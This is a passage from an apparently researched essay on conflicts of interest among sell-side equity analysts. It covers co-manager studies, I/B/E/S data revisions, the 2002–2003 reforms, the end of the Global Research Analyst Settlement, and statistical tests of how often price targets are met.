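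An analyst could honestly upgrade a company before a share sale, because companies often sell shares when they have found something worth investing in. To test this explanation, Ljungqvist and colleagues found 956 equity deals and 879 debt deals that looked as if they should have had co-managers but didn't. If analysts were reacting to the company's prospects, they should have behaved the same way before these deals. But a larger fee or a more valuable client made analysts more favorable only when there were co-manager jobs to win. This is some of the best evidence that the hope of banking business influenced ratings, because it compares similar deals that differed mainly in whether the bank had anything to gain.

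Banks that had taken the smaller role of co-manager in a company's earlier offerings were also 49% more likely to lead one of its later equity deals than banks with no relationship with the company. For example, that would raise a 4% chance to about 6%. The advantage held even when the company had previously used a single lead bank.

The banks that behaved this way were mostly second-tier equity underwriters and large debt underwriters, many of them commercial banks just entering the business. They had less reputation to lose than a bank such as Goldman Sachs. Ljungqvist and colleagues warn that rules against the practice might protect established banks from competition.

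Banks hoping to win a company's business for the first time count as unaffiliated, so these findings are also evidence that comparisons of affiliated and unaffiliated analysts understate the influence of investment banking.

### Switching banks and paying for coverage

Companies' decisions to change banks also suggest what they want from a bank. Krigman, Shaw and Womack (2001) studied companies that went public between 1993 and 1995 and sold more shares within three years. About three in ten changed their lead underwriter. Those companies showed little sign of being unhappy with how their first bank had handled the IPO. They tended to move to more prestigious banks, and to banks that could offer additional coverage from influential analysts.

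Cliff and Denis (2004) examined whether companies going public pay for analyst coverage by accepting a low price for their shares, since they rarely pay for research directly. A company that sells five million shares at $15 gives up $25 million if they immediately trade at $20. The gain goes to the investors who received the shares, and they are often good customers of the bank. Cliff and Denis found that companies gave up more in this way when the lead underwriter covered them afterwards and had an All-Star analyst on its staff. Companies that got less coverage than expected were more likely to change banks for their next share sale, as they might if they felt they hadn't received what they paid for.

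Both studies suggest that companies value coverage, especially by a well-known analyst, which fits the co-manager results. They provide less evidence that companies reward favorable ratings with business. The difference may be small in practice, because only 2% of the ratings in the data Ljungqvist and colleagues used for their study of lead roles were below hold. A company that obtained coverage could be fairly confident, even without a promise, that it wouldn't be hostile.

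### The ratings that changed after the fact

Much of this evidence comes from I/B/E/S, a database of analysts' ratings and forecasts that the data company Thomson Financial maintained. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009) compared seven copies of the database's US ratings history, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Old ratings should be the same in every copy, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records for the same period differed from one download to the next. Some ratings had changed level, others had appeared or disappeared, and some had lost the analyst's name.

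Ljungqvist and colleagues trace most of the missing ratings to a clerical problem. Brokers use different terms for their ratings, so Thomson kept a table that translated each broker's terms into a five-level scale. If a clerk replaced "market perform" with a new spelling, the system could no longer translate that broker's older "market perform" ratings, and they were missing from the next copy of the database. One broker lost 1,716 ratings this way in September 2001, and they reappeared in November 2002. Brokers caused other changes by asking Thomson to restate their old ratings on a new scale.

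The researchers had to withdraw an early version of their paper after Thomson gave them new information, according to WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data*. In the spring of 2007, their inquiries led Thomson to correct the process that was deleting ratings.

Errors like these are particularly harmful to studies of rating changes, because one missing record can remove two changes. Suppose an analyst rates a company a buy in January, a hold in June and a buy again in December. If the hold is missing, the data show neither the downgrade nor the upgrade. A study of how long analysts wait to downgrade would count this analyst as never having downgraded the company. If the analyst worked for a big underwriter, the error would make affiliated analysts look slower to downgrade than they were.

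The older copies misrecorded between 2.7% and 23.6% of upgrades, downgrades and other rating events, judged against a corrected version of the 2007 data. In the copy from 2000, for example, 143 upgrades appeared as downgrades. The banks in the Global Settlement accounted for more of the changed records than chance would predict in the 2000 and 2001 copies, and fewer in later ones. The result of comparing those banks with other brokers could therefore depend partly on when the researcher downloaded the data.

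Ljungqvist and colleagues repeated three standard tests of how well ratings predict returns. The size of the effects differed between copies of the data, but their direction generally didn't. They did not repeat the tests of banking ties, so it is uncertain how much the errors affected those results. The co-manager study corrected for the errors. The 2003 draft on lead roles was written before they were discovered, which is another reason not to put much weight on its finding that upgrades did harm. Agrawal and Chen's estimate of 1.5 points is small enough that errors on this scale could matter, though there is no evidence that the errors produced it.

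Earnings forecast data have the same problem as ratings data. *Analysts' annual earnings forecasts and changes to the I/B/E/S database* compares the 2009 and 2015 versions of the data over the same period. The forecasts in the newer version are more accurate and less biased. A researcher who took the early years from an old copy and the later years from a new one could mistake this change in the database for analysts becoming more honest.

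## What happened when the rules changed

Affiliated analysts may be favorable because of banking pressure, or because companies hire banks whose analysts already like them. It is hard to tell which by comparing banks at a single moment. A new rule makes it easier, because it changes the pressure on analysts while most of the companies, banks and analysts stay the same. If banking business was causing the optimism, affiliated analysts' optimism should fall more than other analysts' when regulators weaken the link between banking and research.

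Suppose affiliated analysts rate 75% of companies a buy before a rule and 50% after it, while unaffiliated analysts go from 65% to 45%. The share of buy ratings fell by 25 percentage points among affiliated analysts and by 20 among unaffiliated analysts, whom the rule barely affected. The 20-point drop common to both groups therefore probably has another cause, and the remaining 5 points are the estimated effect of the rule. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it assumes that both groups' ratings would have changed by the same amount without the rule. It also understates the effect if the rule restrained unaffiliated analysts who were hoping for banking business.

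### What else changed in 2002

Share prices had been falling since 2000, so honest analysts already had reason to cut their ratings, and scandals then gave everyone reason to be careful. Days before the energy company Enron went bankrupt in late 2001, 15 of its 17 analysts still rated it a buy or strong buy, according to *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on the Information Content of Target Prices*. Eliot Spitzer made the Merrill Lynch emails public in April 2002. Analysts who toned down their reports that summer may have been responding more to Spitzer than to any new rule.

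Most brokers also changed their rating scales in 2002, usually from five levels to three. Suppose a broker rates 30% of companies a strong buy, 40% a buy, 28% a hold and 2% a sell. If it merges the top two levels, 70% of its ratings are still buys. If it decides that its old "buy" really meant hold and relabels those ratings, buys drop from 70% to 30%, even though no analyst has changed their mind. Price targets avoid this problem because they are stated in dollars.

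### The rules of 2002 and 2003

In February 2002, two Republican House committee chairmen, Michael Oxley and Richard Baker, announced proposals to loosen the ties between analysts and bankers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity*. The SEC approved the resulting rules, NASD Rule 2711 and a revised NYSE Rule 472, on 10 May. They took effect in stages from July to November.

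Under these rules, bankers could no longer supervise analysts or approve their reports. Firms could not tie analysts' pay to banking work or offer favorable research to win it. Every report had to define the firm's ratings, give the percentages of those ratings that were buys, holds and sells, and disclose banking ties to the company. A price target needed a reasonable basis and a discussion of what might prevent the share from reaching it. The report also had to chart the analyst's past targets against the share price.

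The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 required regulators to write rules on analysts' conflicts, which gave the restrictions a basis in statute. In February 2003 the SEC adopted Regulation AC (Analyst Certification), which requires analysts to certify that their reports reflect their own views and to disclose any pay linked to those views. The rule is aimed at cases like that of Henry Blodget, whose emails contradicted his ratings. It does much less about analysts who are sincerely too optimistic, or who have learned not to put doubts in writing.

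### The Global Settlement

The Global Settlement went further but applied only to the banks that signed it. The first ten were Bear Stearns, Credit Suisse First Boston, Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Piper Jaffray, Salomon Smith Barney and UBS Warburg. A federal court approved their agreements in October 2003. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners followed in 2004.

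The banks had to separate research from investment banking, stop paying analysts for banking work, and keep them out of pitches and roadshows, where a company and its bankers promote an offering to investors. They also had to publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets. For five years, each bank had to offer its customers research from at least three independent firms, which an outside consultant chose.

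Press reports give different totals for the settlement because they count different payments. The SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement* sets out the 2003 amounts.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Penalties and repaid gains, ten banks | $875.0 million |
| Penalties and repaid gains, Grubman and Blodget | $19.0 million |
| Independent research | $432.5 million |
| Investor education | $80.0 million |
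| Total | $1,406.5 million |

Roland (2025) gives the $875 million figure in *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*, but applies it to all twelve banks. The SEC's headline figure was $1.4 billion. The two banks that settled in 2004 bring the total to about $1.5 billion, the figure Stempel (2025) gives in *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*.

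Customers stood to get less than half of the penalties and repaid gains. Nine of the banks paid a total of $775 million. Half of that went into funds for investors, and most of the rest went to the states. Investors qualified only if they had bought certain shares between certain dates through the bank whose research was at issue. Someone who read a Salomon report but bought the shares through another broker got nothing from Salomon's fund.

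The independent research money averaged $8.65 million per bank per year, well below what Salomon had been paying Jack Grubman alone.

The settlement fund also raised a conflict of interest. The original plan was to keep the money in federal court accounts, but the judge pointed out that an affiliate of one defendant managed those accounts for a fee. The parties moved the money to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York instead.

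### Ratings after the reforms

Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman (2006) found in *Buys, Holds, and Sells* that buy ratings fell from about three-quarters of all ratings in mid-2000 to well under half by mid-2003. They thought the requirement to publish each firm's mix of ratings was partly responsible, since a broker might not want every report to show that only 2% of its ratings were sells. But the decline began two years before the rules took effect, so the rules can't explain all of it.

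In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach (2009) found that after the reforms, analysts whose banks had ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it optimistically, though they were still reluctant to rate it pessimistically. This comparison is better evidence of the reforms' effect than the overall decline in buy ratings, because a falling market would have affected both groups. It also suggests that the reforms only partly succeeded, since an analyst reluctant to publish a sell rating can publish a hold instead, which the client may not mind much.

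Kadan and colleagues also found that share prices reacted more strongly to favorable ratings than before, and less strongly to neutral and unfavorable ones. This makes sense if rarer ratings are more informative. Overall, though, ratings became less informative, which they attributed to the coarser scales. Ratings no longer separated the shares an analyst liked best from those the analyst merely liked.

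Guan, Lu and Wong (2012) likewise found that ratings became less optimistic, but found little evidence that recommendations became more profitable for investors or forecasts more accurate. Less biased ratings aren't necessarily more useful. If an analyst can't tell good companies from bad ones, moving a third of the ratings from buy to hold will remove the optimism without helping anyone choose a share.

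The 2002 rules applied to all brokers, but the settlement covered only the sanctioned banks. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) used this difference to compare the two groups in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*. Affiliated analysts' extra optimism fell substantially at the sanctioned banks, but affiliated analysts at other brokers remained biased afterwards.

This is probably the most useful ratings study for judging the effects of the reforms. Both groups of banks went through the same market crash under the same 2002 rules, so neither the crash nor the rules can easily explain why only one group changed. The obvious inference is that the settlement worked and the general rules mostly didn't.

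The banks' improvement after the settlement may not be due to the new restrictions. Regulators chose these banks because their conduct between 1999 and 2001 looked especially bad, and groups chosen at their worst tend to improve anyway. The settlement also embarrassed the banks in public and cost them a lot of money, at the same time as it separated research from investment banking and restricted contact between them. If the banks improved mainly because they feared another scandal, the restrictions on contact may have added little, and the fear would presumably fade with time.

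### Price targets after the reforms

These studies measured ratings. The main evidence on price targets comes from *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on the Information Content of Target Prices*, which used a sample of 216,613 targets to compare those from November 2000 to early September 2002 with those from then until the end of 2006.

Investors evidently took price targets more seriously after the rules changed. One test measured share-price movements, relative to a benchmark, in the three days around a new target. An extra ten percentage points of implied return was associated with an extra 0.176% on the share price before the rules and an extra 0.569% afterwards. The authors call this more than a fourfold increase, but their figures give a ratio of 3.2.

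The new rating scales are unlikely to be the main reason for the increase. Investors who learn less from a rating may pay more attention to the target, but the reaction grew whether a target came with a rating, with only an earnings forecast, or on its own. It also grew at brokers that had not yet changed their scale, though that sample was small. The stronger reaction persisted from 2007 to 2017, excluding the financial crisis, so it wasn't just a brief rise in confidence.

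The same data cast doubt on part of what Kadan and colleagues found. When the researchers took account of price targets published at the same time, the stronger reaction to favorable ratings disappeared, so investors may have been responding to the targets rather than the ratings.

After the rules changed, bias in price targets was "virtually eliminated". The average target was slightly too low and the median error was zero. The errors also became smaller on average.

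This evidence is much weaker than it sounds. The researchers measured bias by comparing each target with the share price a year later. Suppose an analyst always sets targets 15% above the current price. If shares fall by 20% over the next year, the targets turn out 35 points too high, but if shares rise by 15%, they turn out exactly right. Many of the earlier targets covered the crash of 2001 and 2002, and most of the later ones covered the recovery. The test adjusted for how the market had moved before each target, but the measured bias also depends on how it moved afterwards.

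Another of the study's results avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on later prices. Analysts tend to set higher targets, relative to the share price, for companies that raise a lot of outside money and so make good banking clients. This link weakened after the rules changed. A recovering market would not obviously have that effect, since it would lift targets whether or not a company raises money. The finding suggests that banking had been inflating some targets and that the reforms reduced the effect, though it doesn't show that they ended it. The researchers also inferred the pressure from companies' need for money, not from which bank they had hired.

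The study also excluded targets that implied a return above 100%, so that a few extreme values would not distort the averages. This was reasonable and removed fewer than 2% of targets, but five of the seven targets in the enforcement cases tabulated earlier were above that limit. The study therefore provides evidence about ordinary optimism, but very little about targets like the $100 one for InfoSpace.

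The researchers credit the 2002 rules and consider the settlement's extra effect "likely marginal". This may conflict less than it seems to with what Corwin and colleagues found, because the target study covered all brokers together and did not compare sanctioned banks with the rest. Its results held when the researchers dropped the months between July 2002 and April 2003, but the rules and the settlement were both in force after that, so the test can't show which of them mattered.

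### The JOBS Act and quiet periods

In 2012 Congress loosened some restrictions on analysts through the JOBS Act, which aimed to make it easier for companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue to go public. Among other changes, the act let analysts join bankers in meetings with these companies' managers, which earlier rules had restricted.

The act changed the rules on contact but left the limits on analysts' pay alone, which helps separate the effects of the two. Dambra, Field and colleagues found in a 2018 study that the analysts involved became more optimistic and less accurate, which suggests that contact matters even when nobody pays the analyst for a deal. An analyst who has sat through months of meetings may come to share the bankers' enthusiasm or find it awkward to disappoint people they know.

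The act also let companies disclose less and probably changed which companies went public. If the newly public companies were harder to value, forecasts would be less accurate, but not necessarily too high. These changes could therefore explain the loss of accuracy more easily than the rise in optimism.

The act removed the quiet period for these smaller companies too. The 2002 rules had set it at 40 days after an IPO for the banks managing the offering, and FINRA cut it to 10 days for other companies in 2015. Banks commonly wait 25 days anyway, as SpaceX's underwriters did in 2026. A quiet period delays the first report but doesn't change the analyst's incentives when writing it. The delay has some value if it gives investors time to form their own view of the price.

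### When analysts lose a competitor

Competition, like rules, might restrain analysts. If ten analysts cover a company, one honest forecaster is enough to make the other nine look foolish. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) tested this in *Competition and Bias*, using 15 mergers between brokerage firms.

Analysts prefer to cover companies they like, so a simple comparison of heavily and lightly covered companies would confuse the effects of competition among analysts with the effects of a company's popularity. Mergers between brokers help avoid this problem. When two brokers merge and each has an analyst covering the same oil company, the new firm usually doesn't need both, so the oil company loses an analyst for reasons that have little to do with its prospects.

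Hong and Kacperczyk compared companies that both merging brokers had covered with similar companies that they hadn't. In the year after a merger, the companies both brokers had covered lost some coverage, and their remaining earnings forecasts became more optimistic relative to those for the other companies, so competition seems to reduce bias.

The study measured earnings forecasts and didn't establish whether banking business or something else caused the optimism. It still complicates the argument over regulation, because if strict rules make research so expensive that banks stop covering small companies, the remaining analysts face less competition and some of the rules' benefit is lost.

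### Rule 2241 and the motions to end the settlement

The settlement's drafters expected general rules to replace it eventually and wrote this into the agreements. The banks asked for an early release, and in March 2010 the court removed or changed some of the requirements. According to Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, bankers still couldn't influence the research budget or decide which companies analysts covered, and the research and banking departments had to stay physically apart. The court turned down one of the requested changes. At another point it agreed to let analysts and bankers question a company together before an offering if a chaperone was present, as described in Davis Polk's *Modifications to Global Research Settlement Pave Way for Chaperoned Research*.

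In 2015 FINRA replaced NASD Rule 2711 with Rule 2241, which covers the same conflicts but gives firms more discretion over how to manage them.

| | Global Settlement, before it ended | FINRA Rule 2241 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | The surviving settlement banks | All brokers, with lighter rules for those that do very little banking |
| Contact between bankers and analysts | Banned, with narrow exceptions that often needed a chaperone | Some kinds banned, with barriers that each firm designs for the rest |
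| Analysts' pay for banking work | Banned | Banned |
| Analysts soliciting banking business | Banned | Banned |

Ropes & Gray summarized examples from the banks' lawyers of how far the settlement went. A banker couldn't ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, listen silently while an analyst spoke to a company's managers, or tell an analyst that a client wanted an introduction. The ban on asking for dial-in details seems unlikely to have made price targets less biased.

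On 25 June 2025, Piper Sandler and Stifel asked the court to release them from the settlement. Their predecessors, Piper Jaffray and Thomas Weisel, were the two smallest banks in it. According to Stempel, the two firms argued that nearly all their rivals had to follow only the 2015 rule, while the big banks under the settlement had far more clients and could bear the cost more easily. Other banks filed similar motions. On 5 December the SEC (2025) agreed to end the remaining requirements, subject to the court's approval.

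The court approved the change, according to *Time to Move On*, an article by FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook. He wrote it before a January 2026 FINRA meeting on research, so the approval came within about two months of the SEC's consent.

### Whether the settlement was still needed

SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda (2025), in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, argued that the settlement's requirements were outdated and expensive, and that rules made through public consultation are better than terms negotiated in an enforcement case. He cited Regulation AC and Rule 2241 as protections that had developed since 2004. That is true of Rule 2241, but Regulation AC dates from February 2003, before the settlement, so regulators at the time evidently didn't think it was enough.

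Uyeda also said it was no coincidence that Wall Street had produced much less research since 2004, especially on smaller companies. Piper and Stifel made a similar point about the cost of compliance. The settlement probably made research more expensive at the banks it covered, and it stopped them from rewarding analysts for bringing in deals. But it bound only twelve banks, and trading commissions, which had paid for much research, had been shrinking for decades. Cook, who also supported ending the settlement, seems closer to the truth in attributing the decline in coverage to "a variety of factors".

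Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC in the 1990s, opposed the decision in the Wall Street Journal on 21 December 2025, under the headline "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again". By Cook's account, Levitt was particularly concerned about losing the rule that bankers and analysts could talk only with a chaperone. He cited the Toys "R" Us case, in which an analyst at a bank outside the settlement had helped solicit business.

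Cook replied that analysts at settlement banks had done the same thing in the same case, so the settlement hadn't stopped them, and that FINRA had punished both groups under its ordinary rules. This is a fair answer to Levitt's example, but it is less reassuring about the rules, since FINRA's own ban on soliciting business applied to all ten banks and didn't stop them either. The conduct also predated Rule 2241, so the case isn't evidence of how well that rule works.

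Cook added that regulators had brought many research cases since 2003, none of them under the settlement. That could mean the settlement was redundant, or that the banks had obeyed it.

Two senior SEC officials, Jamie Selway and Keith Cassidy, also defended the decision. Lofchie reported in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement* that they called the current rules "broader in scope" and "more enforceable in practice", and accused critics of nostalgia. The rules are certainly broader. By Cook's count, they cover more than 250 other firms that do some research.

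Broader rules aren't necessarily stronger, though, and none of these officials addresses the finding that affiliated analysts stayed biased at banks that had only the general rules to follow. The best reply is that Rule 2241 may work better than the 2002 rules, which Corwin and colleagues were mostly studying, but that needs evidence. The JOBS Act findings point the other way, because they suggest that contact alone can make analysts more optimistic, and the settlement restricted contact more tightly. However, the act let analysts into meetings about a live deal, which is much more involved than passing on a phone number. Regulators could have dropped the sillier restrictions and kept the chaperones for conversations about particular companies.

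### After the settlement

The law firm Simpson Thacher, in *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), expected the termination to have limited practical effect because Rule 2241 imposes many of the same restrictions. A bank can now let its bankers and analysts talk without a chaperone, but it can also keep the chaperones if its lawyers prefer them. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which banks have kept them.

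Researchers could repeat Corwin and colleagues' comparison in reverse, checking whether affiliated analysts at the former settlement banks become more optimistic than those elsewhere. They could do this fairly soon, using ratings or the returns implied by price targets. Testing whether the targets are less accurate will take longer, since a 12-month target from January 2026 doesn't expire until January 2027. Several of the released banks published reports on SpaceX in July 2026, but one very large IPO in an unusual year can't substitute for a proper comparison.

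Rule 2241 may change. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, called for updates to it in *Form Meets Function* (2025). In October 2026, FINRA listed research among its current priorities, aiming to streamline the rules as far as the statutes allow, and was still collecting opinions. Lofchie, a lawyer who comments on financial regulation, wants to go further and cut back or remove the rules on how banks pay analysts. That would be a much bigger change than ending the settlement. Both the settlement and the general rules banned paying analysts for banking work, and that ban directly targets the incentive that Groysberg and colleagues found in one bank's pay records.

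## How often price targets are met

Rules on analyst research can remove only the errors that conflicts of interest cause. To judge how large those errors are, researchers need to know how far price targets usually miss and how far they would miss without those conflicts.

### Three ways to score a target

Suppose a share trades at $100 and an analyst sets a 12-month target of $120. Researchers can check whether the price is at or above $120 when the 12 months end, or whether it reached $120 at any time during them. They can also measure the absolute error, which is the gap between the target and the final price as a share of the starting price:

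absolute error = |*T* − *P*₁₂| / *P*₀,

where *T* is the target, *P*₁₂ is the price after 12 months and *P*₀ is the price when the analyst set the target.

| What the share does | At or above $120 at the end | Reaches $120 at some time | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks at $124, ends at $104 | No | Yes | 16% |
| Climbs steadily to $170 | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Peaks at $119, ends at $118 | No | No | 2% |

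The forecast in the last row was almost perfect but fails both yes-or-no tests, while the one in the middle row passes both even though its target was $50 too low. *Target Price Accuracy in Equity Research* (Bonini, Zanetti and colleagues, 2010) argued for scores that measure the size of an error as well as whether the price reached the target. But the absolute error also counts a price above the target as a mistake, even though investors who held the share to $170 would be happy with the result.

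Cautious targets also score better on the yes-or-no tests. A $100 share will nearly always reach a target of $101. Bilinski, Lyssimachou and Walker point out in *Target Price Accuracy* that an investor who sells on reaching such a target may give up most of the gain. When a target is below the current price, they count it as met if the price falls that far.

### The track records

In *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?*, Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013) compared price targets for US shares from 2000 to 2009 with later prices. The price was at or above the target after 12 months in 38% of cases, and had reached it at some point during those months in 64%. The average absolute error was 45%. On average, the targets implied returns 15 percentage points higher than the actual returns.

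Much lower figures from earlier drafts are still in circulation, but the published figures are the ones to use. CXO Advisory's *Do Stocks Ever Hit Analyst Target Prices?* summarises a March 2005 draft, in which only 26% of targets were met at the end and 35% at some time. That draft used about 100,000 targets from 1997 to 2002, a period that included the whole technology crash and almost none of the recovery. The period can't be the only reason for the difference, because a 2007 draft covered the same years and put the share met at some time at 45%. The selection of targets or the scoring must also have changed.

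Hashim and Strong's *Do formal risk assessments improve analysts’ target price accuracy?* collects most of the other records. The table also includes the 16-country figure from Bilinski and colleagues.

| Targets | Years | Price reached the target at some time |
|---|---|---|
| 818 by top-ranked US analysts | 1997–1999 | 54.3% |
| 492,647 for US shares | 2000–2009 | 64% |
| 10,939 for Italian shares | 2000–2006 | 33.1% |
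| 1,000 reports on German shares | 2002–2004 | 56.5% |
| Shares in 16 countries | 2002–2009 | 59.1% |

These rates are a poor basis for ranking analysts, because they depend heavily on how large a gain the targets imply. The first row comes from Asquith, Mikhail and Au (2005), which studied stars from the fund managers' poll. Their rate is lower than that of US analysts in general, shown in the second row. In the 2005 study, the price reached 74.4% of the targets that implied a gain of up to 10%, and fewer than 25% of those that implied a gain of 70% or more.

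The Italian figure comes from an unusually complete sample. Italian law required brokers to publish their research, and Bonini and colleagues collected it by hand from 47 firms. A commercial database held only about a third as many reports for the same years. Brokers choose whether to contribute to such databases, so records from elsewhere may make analysts look more accurate than they are. The Italian sample also starts in 2000, just before a long fall in share prices. For Italian companies between 2002 and 2009, Bilinski and colleagues found that 54.0% of targets were met at some time.

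Results can differ noticeably even between drafts of the same study. One draft of the 16-country study gives a rate of 59.1% and an average absolute error of 44.7%, and another gives 55.9% and 47.7%. The country with the lowest rate is Italy in one draft and the United States in the other. A gap of three or four points between two studies is therefore not worth explaining.

Bonini and colleagues also found much larger errors for strong buys (37%) than for buys (21%) or holds (10%). However, where a broker used only three ratings, they reclassified a buy as a strong buy if its target implied a return above 20%, so the difference partly reflects the same pattern of higher targets missing by more.

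### What chance alone would give

Judging a rate of 64% requires knowing what rate an analyst with no skill would get. The lognormal random walk, a standard model of share prices, gives a rough answer. In this model, past prices don't help predict future ones, and the logarithm of the price moves by random steps that follow a bell curve.

Take the $100 share with the $120 target again. Suppose its expected return is 8% a year, compounded continuously, and its volatility is 35%, which means that its yearly returns have a standard deviation of roughly 35 percentage points. The calculation needs three quantities:

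- *b* = ln(120/100) = 0.182, the distance to the target in logarithms
- *s* = 0.35, the volatility
- *m* = 0.08 − 0.35²/2 = 0.019, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the price

With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, the chance that the price ends the year at or above the target is

Φ((*m* − *b*)/*s*) = Φ(−0.467) = 32%.

The chance that it touches the target at some time is

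Φ((*m* − *b*)/*s*) + *e*^(2*mb*/*s*²) × Φ((−*m* − *b*)/*s*) = 0.320 + 1.057 × 0.283 = 62%.

The second figure is nearly double the first because a price that reaches $120 is about as likely to finish the year below $120 as above it. So for every path that finishes above the target, roughly one other reaches it but finishes below.

| Target on a $100 share | Ends at or above it | Touches it at some time |
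|---|---|---|
| $105 | 47% | 90% |
| $110 | 41% | 80% |
| $120 | 32% | 62% |
| $150 | 13% | 26% |
| $170 | 7% | 14% |

An analyst who knew nothing about companies and always set targets 20% above the current price would score 32% and 62% on such shares. Bradshaw and colleagues' analysts scored 38% and 64%. The comparison is rough, because a proper test of skill would require calculating the odds separately for each target and share. The match also depends on the assumptions. If only daily closing prices count, the 62% "touched" rate falls to about 59%. Still, the similarity makes a high "touched" rate very weak evidence that analysts can forecast.

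The touched rate also depends on the share's volatility. If volatility is 60% instead of 35%, the chance of touching $120 rises to 72%, and if it is 20%, the chance falls to 47%. Analysts of biotechnology companies should therefore have a higher touched rate than analysts of water companies, if both set targets the same percentage above the current price. But in the 2005 draft that CXO Advisory summarises, volatile shares were less likely to reach their targets. Analysts may have set targets too high for these shares, many of which had just been through the crash.

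Much of the absolute error is unavoidable as well. On the share with 35% volatility, the $120 target misses by $33 on average. An analyst who knew the true expected return and set a target of $108 would still miss by $30. If the volatility is 50%, as it might be for a small technology company, the average misses are $46 and $43. Even an honest, well-informed analyst of volatile shares would do little better than an average error of 45%.

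A recent Australian tally also looks much like chance. Market Index's *Why your ASX stocks never hit analyst target prices* (2026) compared the average targets for 217 shares on 8 April 2025 with their prices on 16 April 2026, and only 42 ended within 10% of their target.

| Final price compared with the target | Australian shares | Random walk, $120 target |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% below | 52.5% | 57% |
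| Within 10% | 19.4% | 20% |
| More than 10% above | 28.1% | 23% |

The close match is partly luck, because all 217 targets cover the same year. Most of the shares that beat their targets by the widest margins were miners, many of them gold producers, and the rare-earths miner Lynas ended 203% above its target. The most accurate targets were mostly for slow-moving shares. The insurer QBE finished exactly on its target of $22.91, probably more because of the nature of insurance than because of its analysts' skill.

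Market Index says the typical price target is off by about 45 percentage points. That figure is the standard deviation of the errors, which a few very large errors can inflate. If the errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, the average miss would be about 36 points.

### Whether simple forecasts do as well

To test for skill, Bilinski and colleagues compared analysts' targets with a simple forecast that each share would repeat its return of the previous 12 months. Analysts' absolute errors were 9.8% smaller than the forecast's, and their targets were at least as accurate in 74.5% of cases.

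This rule is easy to beat. It predicts that a share that has just risen by 60% will rise by another 60%. If a share's returns in different years are unrelated, the rule's error includes the randomness of both last year and next year. Its typical error is then √2, or about 1.41, times the error from forecasting the share's true average return every year. Forecasting that average would therefore reduce the error by about 29%, roughly three times the reduction analysts achieve.

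Analysts also did better than forecasts based on the whole market's return over the previous year or on the price-earnings ratio of the company's industry. The market forecast is harder to beat because the market's return varies less than a single share's. But it too did poorly over a period that included the crash of 2008, which followed a good year for the market.

*Accuracy of European Stock Target Prices* (2021) covers 50 large European companies from 2004 to 2019. It compares analysts' average targets with a more sensible simple forecast, the current price grown at the share's own average past return. Changes in the targets explained 0.0% of the variation in later price changes and changes in the simple forecast explained 0.1%, a difference too small to matter.

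The test was severe because it examined whether a rise in the target from one week to the next preceded a rise in the share price in the matching week a year later. An analyst could be right about a company's prospects without knowing which week the price would respond. The sample also consists of the companies that had stayed longest in a leading index, which leaves out many that did badly, the ones for which a good analyst could be most useful. The result is still evidence against treating a target as a forecast, because the analysts had no detectable advantage over a line drawn through past prices, even though these are some of the most closely studied companies in Europe.

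### Whether some analysts are persistently better

A few analysts might be highly skilled even if the average analyst isn't. Bradshaw and colleagues found that differences between analysts persist, but called the effect economically weak. Bilinski and colleagues were more positive. In their data, analysts with better records later set more accurate targets, as did those who followed more companies or specialised in fewer countries. Analysts with more experience of a company made smaller errors, but their targets were no more likely to be met.

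These findings are more compatible than they sound, since an ability can be real but too small to use. Bilinski and colleagues suggest that the sample period explains much of the remaining disagreement with the 2007 draft by Bradshaw and Brown, which found no persistence in accuracy. In their own data, the link between past and present accuracy was much weaker during the financial crisis, when falling prices outweighed the differences between analysts.

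Persistent accuracy doesn't always reflect skill. An analyst who covers electricity companies will have smaller errors every year than one who covers biotechnology, and an analyst who habitually sets low targets will meet more of them. A fair ranking must adjust for volatility and for the height of the target, as Bilinski and colleagues did.

A more basic problem for a reader who wants to pick out a good analyst is that small differences in accuracy can take decades to detect. Suppose one analyst truly meets 43% of targets after 12 months and another meets 38%. A researcher would need about 1,500 independent targets from each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. An analyst who covers 15 companies and updates each target every quarter would need 25 years to produce that many. In practice it would take longer, because targets for similar companies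 tend to succeed or fail together.

The contents of a report may be a better guide to its accuracy. Hashim and Strong studied US reports from 2008 and 2009, some of which included a bull–bear analysis, with separate values for the company if things went well or badly. Morgan Stanley's range of $75 to $600 for SpaceX is an example. After matching similar reports, they estimated that price-target errors in the reports with this analysis would have been 23.7% larger without it. Working through a bad case may restrain an analyst's optimism, or careful analysts may simply be more likely to do it. The two years also included a crash, when thinking about bad cases was unusually useful. Analysts with a banking tie were more likely to include the analysis, so its presence doesn't indicate that a report is free of conflicts.

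### Whether affiliated analysts miss by more

Affiliated analysts set more optimistic targets than other analysts. *Gender composition and conflicts of interest in the financial industry* (Charalambous, Duboisee De Ricquebourg and colleagues, 2025) found that this was still true in the US after 2004, when the main reforms were in place. *Sell-Side Analyst Research and Reported Conflicts of Interest* (Arand and Kerl, 2015) examined the conflicts that one large investment bank disclosed in its reports, and found that the bank set more optimistic targets for companies with which it had more business ties.

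But two studies cited by Hashim and Strong, De Vincentiis (2010) and Kerl (2011), concluded that affiliation made no difference to the size of the errors. Kerl used the 1,000 German reports from the earlier table.

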